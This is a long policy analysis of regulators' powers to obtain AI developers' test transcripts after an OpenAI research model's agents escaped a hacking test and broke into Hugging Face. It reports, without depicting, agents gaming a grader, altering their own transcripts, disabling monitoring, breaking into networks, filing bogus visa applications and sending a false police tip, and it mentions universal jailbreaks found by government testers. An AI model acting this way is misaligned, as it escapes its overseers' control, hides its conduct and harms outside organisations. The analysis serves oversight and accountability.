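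A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

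The Commission has some support in the text. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's live servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside the laboratory. The Commission can also point out that the Act applies to some extent before release, because a provider must notify the Commission on learning that a model in development will be among the most advanced.

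Another argument comes from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model that breaks into another company's systems no longer qualifies for this exception. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and the same recital repeats the exemption for research models.

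On the Act's wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument about the research model. It would be odd if a model legally became a "general-purpose AI model" when it broke out of a test. But it is also odd that a company can avoid scrutiny of a dangerous model by not selling it, and a court might be reluctant to read the Act that way.

The Commission may not need to win that argument. The other agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web described as OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI had to keep it secure and to assess and reduce its systemic risks, including risks from its development. Officials could then use Article 91 to ask for Sol's transcripts from the attack. Sol's agents shared message boards with the research model's agents, so those transcripts would contain much of what the research model wrote. It is less clear whether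 the Commission could also demand the research model's own transcripts as necessary to understand what Sol did.

OpenAI does not seem to have relied on the exemption at first. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so as a precaution, without accepting that the Act applied.

### What the AI Office has asked for

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice. It says these meetings, in which providers explain how they assess and reduce risks, will continue and may intensify now that the Office has formal powers. Engineers may be more open in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked. However, the fines for incomplete answers apply to formal requests, so a company takes less of a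 risk by leaving something out of a conversation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, thought understated them. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

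Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that week that officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

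In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

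These requests may have been the August letters or new ones. The topics Virkkunen listed in October were much the same as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the requests followed advice from the Commission's scientific advisers, who met on 9 October. One topic, security, bears directly on the attacks. ‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

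As reported, though, these questions concern a company's practices, so a developer can answer them with policies and descriptions of its safeguards, without sending a transcript. A description of OpenAI's monitoring would probably have seemed adequate even in June, when staff found the message board and let the test continue.

By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of a model, an order under Article 93 or a fine, but four months is early. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The team responsible for that law also had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

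### Who would do the reading?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits them to reading transcripts of break-ins. In July, Fortune reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

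Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has 140 staff, but some of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI, so its safety unit is a better comparison. Even if all 38 new staff joined that unit, it would have about 80 people, half of what Pour Demain recommends, to supervise every advanced developer that sells in the EU.

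The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. If a simple majority agrees, the panel can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk, which allows an evaluation to begin. With the support of a third of its members, it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Euronews reported that the panel's experts worried that many incidents may go unreported.

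One of its members is Hjalmar Wijk of METR, so the Commission already has an adviser who has read some of the Hugging Face transcripts, though his agreement with OpenAI may limit what he can share. Before appointing him to evaluate an OpenAI model, the Commission would have to consider any contracts between him and the company over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but most of the very few people who have read transcripts like these did so through an agreement with a developer.

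Most of what the readers find will stay private. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have to protect the company's secrets, and the Commission may disclose confidential material from its proceedings only in limited circumstances. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body sees information withheld from the public and acts on the public's behalf. She thinks the Act broadly achieves this on paper. This arrangement would not give Casar the public release he wanted, and university researchers would have to rely on another law, such as the Digital Services Act, where it applies.

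Söderlund is less confident about national authorities, because they have so much to supervise and many AI systems are hard to understand even with full access. The work will also be spread across many offices. Financial supervisors will oversee banks' credit-scoring systems, and data protection authorities will generally oversee police use of AI. In August 2026 the Commission was still reminding member states to designate these authorities properly and give them enough resources.

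*Two EU countries probe AI Act's bans, but legal challenges loom* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in April 2025 that two member states were looking into six possible breaches of the Act's outright bans on certain uses of AI, more than a year before the enforcement powers began. However, the national authorities' right to demand logs from high-risk systems remains untested. The Omnibus has given them until December 2027 to find staff who can read those logs.

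## What can American states demand to see?

On 20 August 2026, four days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests, Alabama's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, ordered OpenAI by subpoena to hand over its records of the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law. States can also require companies to report certain incidents without being asked, as California has done since January 2026.

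Incident reporting takes little work from a state, but the company writes the report, and it has to do so only when an incident fits the law's definition. A state can use a subpoena to demand the transcripts themselves, though the company has a strong reason to send as little as its lawyers think it can.

### What California makes companies report

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

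A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Later updates are optional. Europe's Code of Practice calls for considerably more detail.

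Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Nothing in SB 53 lets the state ask for the transcripts or logs behind these documents. The office must review the incident reports developers send it, but the law gives it no power to question developers or inspect their systems. The law also doesn't require developers to keep transcripts. Its only rule on keeping records is that a developer who redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years.

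The public sees even less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may, however, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information. As KQED points out, California requires companies to disclose when hackers steal people's data, but has no similar rule for when an AI system escapes.

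An employee could tell the state what a report leaves out. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing certain staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects only people whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. An engineer who looked after OpenAI's research network and noticed the message board might not qualify. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give its users monthly updates.

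The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. California State Assembly staff wrote in a September 2025 analysis that late amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million and had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry.

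### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury | Nobody has reported stolen frontier weights or an injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true: one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | The law lists cyberattacks by unsupervised AI as a possible cause, but nobody has reported harm on this scale |
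| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was plainly right about the first three kinds. OpenAI had never released its research model, which is the main obstacle under Europe's AI Act but made no difference here, because SB 53's definitions do not depend on release. Whoever files a report must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

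The last kind is harder to rule out. The law's exclusion covers only a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym is a test of hacking, although KQED says the law excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Agents in that test looked for ways to fool the grader, and some altered their own transcripts. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to measure that. OpenAI had a respectable case for not reporting, since the agents were trying to pass a test and did limited damage, but Snow's answer was more definite than the law's text.

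He also gave it 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings from the transcripts. Under SB 53, the office had no power to ask for those transcripts, so it had to rely largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to say when judging whether the models had been deceptive.

A later case may fit the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply. OpenAI may have filed a report about them, but the public can't tell because reports are confidential.

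The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but the current threshold excludes the near misses that regulators would most want to study. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

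Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits, and the auditors might have asked to see test records even if no one had been hurt.

### Changing the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

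OpenAI proposed defining such an incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face incident. It would probably not cover the German wiki, where agents took nothing confidential, or the message boards and break-ins inside OpenAI's own network, so these early warnings would still go unreported. As Constantin describes it, the proposal would not give the state access to transcripts either.

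The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills. On 31 August legislators approved a different measure, SB 813, which would create a system for independently assessing AI safety risks, as MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline matters less if the definition of an incident leaves out attacks like the one on Hugging Face. New York also put its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. This may suit the office better than an emergency agency would, because a financial regulator is used to examining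 companies' records.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says SB 53 relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and gives government the power to check their claims. The report also says that how California sorts incident reports will shape how it manages AI risks for years, and that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

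SB 53 fits the trusting part of that description better than the verifying part. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but an official sorting incident reports has little more than a date, a short statement and the company's reasons for thinking the incident qualifies. That may be enough to decide which report to read first, but checking whether a report is true would require records that SB 53 doesn't provide.

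The office now employs someone who knows the subject, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report. Another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### What Alabama demanded

State attorneys general can investigate an AI company without an AI law. In June 2026, a month before the attack, 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in early August 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to preserve everything relating to the attack. Such a letter is useful even before investigators know what to ask for, because records may otherwise be deleted when their retention periods end.

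Alabama went further. The Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* made 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days, until 10 a.m. on 14 September, to answer them.

| Requests | What OpenAI had to provide | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The names of everyone at OpenAI involved, and all documents | The July intrusion and the tests that led to it |
| 3–4 | A list of every network, account, credential and computer involved, and everything on how OpenAI found out | The July intrusion |
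| 5–6 | A description of the safety measures, with documents | The tests that led to the intrusion |
| 7 | Everything on the unreleased model | No limit |
| 8–9 | The names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised concerns about the safety or security of testing, with documents | No limit |
| 10 | Enough documents to establish all damage and loss | The July intrusion |
| 11 and 15 | Everything on other cases in which models found or used credentials for public services | No limit |
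| 12 | Everything on other unauthorised intrusions by models | No limit |
| 13 | Everything on notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and on OpenAI's response | No limit |
| 14 | Everything on policies and oversight for safe testing, including complaints that there were none | No limit |
| 16 | Everything on tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, including ExploitGym | Current and past |

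None of the requests uses the word "transcript" or "log", but the subpoena defines a document as any record, however it was created or stored. That includes transcripts and the raw chain of thought. Read literally, Request 7 might also include the research model's weights.

Alabama's "July 2026 Intrusion" covers any incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer or network. This appears to include the break-in to OpenAI's research cluster after 13 July, which METR and Redwood could not examine. The requests with no time limit also cover earlier events, including the first message boards in May and the German wiki.

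OpenAI also had less control over what to leave out. It could withhold or black out material covered by legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers, but had to list each item and explain why it was privileged. For any relevant record that no longer existed, it had to say who destroyed it, when and why. The person who assembled the response had to swear that nobody had concealed or altered anything.

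Meeting these demands in full by 14 September would have been nearly impossible. OpenAI had already decided against assembling the full data for METR and Redwood because it would take too long. Both sides' lawyers usually negotiate a narrower set of records, and a state that wants more has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The wide wording gives Alabama a strong negotiating position but is little help in deciding which records to read.

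The format instructions in Alabama's subpoena seem to have been written for emails. The state wanted documents as images of letter-sized pages, with searchable text alongside. At 500 words a page, a transcript of one million words would become 2,000 images, and many of the transcripts METR and Redwood received were several times longer. The required data fields include the people blind-copied on an email and the time set for an Outlook reminder, but not which model wrote an entry or which tool it called. Alabama also allowed databases in their original form, which would be much easier to search. Searching them would still take computing power and skill that the division that issued the subpoena, which handles consumer complaints, may not have.

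### What California got

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack, and on 30 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its for-profit business.

California says in its complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), that OpenAI had answered the subpoena with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, which described only some of the incidents and only in general terms. If so, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state, who can legally demand records, had seen far less of the agents' behaviour than three investigators who came by invitation.

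Much of the case therefore rests on what was already public. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI wants credit for openness, but its most candid publications are now evidence against it. Other developers may decide to publish less.

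OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's May report had found only 44 incidents across four companies, though METR may have counted differently. Without the state's questions, the public might not have learned that OpenAI had left most of its cases undisclosed.

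A total doesn't show how serious each case was, what the agents intended or whether OpenAI fixed the cause. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about these incidents. It also says that OpenAI and others have found similar attacks by OpenAI's agents since July, including attacks on government databases that hold sensitive health information.

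Bonta's announcement lists two legal claims: that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and so creates a "public nuisance", and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public. The announcement doesn't list a separate claim under SB 53, although that law penalises large developers that ignore their own published safety frameworks or mislead people about catastrophic risk. This is probably because the older laws don't require him to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

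OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix it, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes. But in the reply Boone quotes, Pusateri doesn't address the claim that OpenAI withheld records, and OpenAI could redact the independent report he points to.

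Suing gives Bonta stronger tools than he had in September. In a civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. OpenAI will probably ask the court to keep sensitive transcripts confidential, so even if the state gets them, the public may not see them until a trial, or at all.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every user the company's statements misled.

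An order on how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more than the penalties, particularly if it let outsiders check compliance. Bonta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general won something similar in August 2026, when they announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children. An independent auditor will oversee Meta's compliance.

In September Bonta was also one of 25 attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. They wanted government-led investigations of incidents, with a broad mandate, "direct access to books and records" and public findings. They also asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. Some federal bills at the time would override such laws.

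## What do the American, British and Chinese governments get to see?

Twenty-five attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations of AI incidents. The federal government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has no power to run such investigations, and it tests a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute works on similar terms with about eight times the money.

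The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand records, and in October 2026 it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months and lets several agencies inspect them. But the rules mostly concern tracing users and banned content, and they don't require logs to include an agent's reasoning.

### The American testing centre

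The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

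In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the older ones to fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements provide for evaluations before release, assessments afterwards, and joint research. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

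The announcement doesn't mention records of models in use. "Post-deployment assessment" seems to mean testing a model again once it is on sale, rather than reading what customers' agents did with it. This matters less for some purposes, because a test produces its own transcripts. If the centre tests a model on a practice network, it can see every command the model runs without asking the developer for a log, though it may still need the developer's help to see the raw chain of thought.

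But the centre sees only what happens in its own tests. If it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a laboratory, it might have discovered that the model cheats when an exercise is impossible, but it could not have learned that OpenAI's own agents were leaving one another messages.

Testing does get flaws fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

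The centre's remit is narrower for American models than for foreign ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" leave room to study American agents that deceive their developers, and the centre has published a research post on agents that cheat in tests. But a remit intended to cover a government investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably list different risks.

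According to the same page, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government and is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Representing the industry overseas puts the centre in an awkward position if its own tests of American systems turn out badly.

### Who the testers answer to

In November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre gets $10 million a year and that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre in an acting capacity. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

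Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had similarly relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, according to The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

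Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Both could be right. I would be more inclined to see the lack of published reports as a sign of interference if the centre had steady leadership, but it has lost two directors in a year and may just not be getting much done. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while the reports stay private.

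NIST still displays an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model is open-weight, so the centre could download and test it without anyone's agreement.

### The framework the White House won't publish

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of the most advanced AI models to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use a model for 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do.

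No developer has to take part. According to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any authority to make developers get a licence or permit for a model, or clear it with the government first.

The details were to go into a voluntary framework by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter of 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they object to a confidential process that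 gives the government priority access. A day later, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Governments have a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to pass questions they had seen, and a good test of hacking ability also shows readers how to hack. Neither reason applies to the terms of access. Unless those terms are published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials may ask a developer for transcripts of its own tests, or may only prompt a model for 30 days and read its responses.

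On 29 September the administration added a second executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". Burke found that the administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance.

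### Twenty visa applications

The approach stopped sounding voluntary after about ten days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not broken into its systems. Police in Philadelphia also reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

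The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group set up to deal with the industry, responded that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). This sounds much broader than California's SB 53, because the statement covers "incidents involving their models" with no minimum level of harm. SB 53 would almost certainly not count 20 bogus visa applications as a critical safety incident.

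It may also be much weaker. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies but cites no law and sets no penalty. Curi and colleagues note that it leaves enforcement unclear. The statement also doesn't set a time limit for "immediately"; Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the Force on 9 October. It asks companies to disclose incidents and cooperate with law enforcement, but doesn't require them to keep logs or hand them over.

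The visa episode shows why the developer's copy matters. The State Department had the applications on its own computers, one of them since May, but it seems to have taken Anthropic's records to establish that an AI had filled them in.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can compel

When the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, it can demand information without a memorandum. It does this by issuing a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, so a company can delay complying.

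The FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make top AI executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

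The text of the demands is not public. "Documents concerning security incidents" could easily include transcripts, as Alabama's subpoena did. But in a consumer protection case, the FTC has to connect what an agent did to how the company treated consumers, for instance by comparing the company's advertising with what its staff knew. An email in which an engineer warns that the safeguards don't work may therefore be more useful than a long record of the agent's reasoning.

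Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, and Curi's source expected demands to outside AI organisations later. The FTC might get some of the evidence more directly from these organisations. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI quoted much more raw chain of thought than the company let them publish. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from a federal demand, so the FTC might be able to get the unpublished quotations from the evaluators, if they kept a copy. Some developers might respond by letting evaluators take less material away.

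Whatever the FTC obtains this way will mostly stay private, because the law exempts it from public records requests. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can negotiate or win an order. Its orders against technology companies have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. A similar order could give someone outside the company a continuing right to examine how a developer tests its models, which would be more useful than one large delivery of documents.

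The FTC's independence from the White House is uncertain. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. Ferguson is investigating two AI companies while helping to run the president's policy towards the whole industry. So far this seems to have made the FTC more aggressive, but if the White House changed its mind, the inquiry could end before the FTC had read many records.

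### What Congress might add

Only Congress could turn the testing centre's invitations into a right of access. One proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the centre and a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his first order. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill.

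Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government's case would depend heavily on whether officials could get the developer's records first, because the best evidence of such a risk would probably be in the model's transcripts.

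### Britain: access by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. No statute gives it a right to test anything, although the government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

At a summit in November 2023, companies told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that governments could test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the main developers had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and later that year it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an updated Claude and OpenAI's o1.

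In September 2025, OpenAI gave the fullest account of what the institute gets. The institute had been attacking the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons. For these tests, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models trained not to refuse, and its internal guidance on what to block. It also switched off some protections on request so that the testers could study others separately, and let them read the chain of thought of its safety monitor, the model that checks conversations for dangerous content.

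That last item is unusual, and it let the testers find out why an attack had worked. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says these led it to change the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers.

Anthropic also reported that month that government testers from Britain and the United States had found a "universal jailbreak", one method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic says it redesigned part of its safeguards in response, instead of just blocking that method. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which are more likely to write about advice they took than advice they ignored. But the accounts describe specific engineering changes, prompted by testers who had no power to order them.

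Money helps explain the difference from the United States. The institute says it has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it larger than the European AI Office's safety unit. It wrote Inspect, a free program that tests models and saves a transcript of every run, so its staff routinely read agents' transcripts.

The institute also publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but this was getting harder. For one kind of biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The institute withholds some findings, partly because an account of a working attack would help attackers, and partly because it wants the companies to keep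 sending it models.

The access OpenAI described covered its models and safeguards, but not customers' conversations or the logs of its internal tests. If officials in London had wanted the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, the institute could only have asked for them.

Other British bodies can legally require companies to hand over information. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can fine a company that refuses up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has similar powers over online services under the Online Safety Act. Both would need a legal reason connected with personal data or online harm. The Information Commissioner would have one if an agent broke into a company and copied customers' addresses, but probably neither body would if an agent only left messages for other agents.

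### China: six months of logs

China has no single AI law, so the duties to keep records are spread across several rules. The table lists the main binding ones.

| Rule | In force since | What companies must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Network logs, for at least six months |
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Network logs, as other laws require |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Records of users' illegal activity, which companies must also report |
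| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | For at least six months, logs identifying users who asked for AI content without a visible label |

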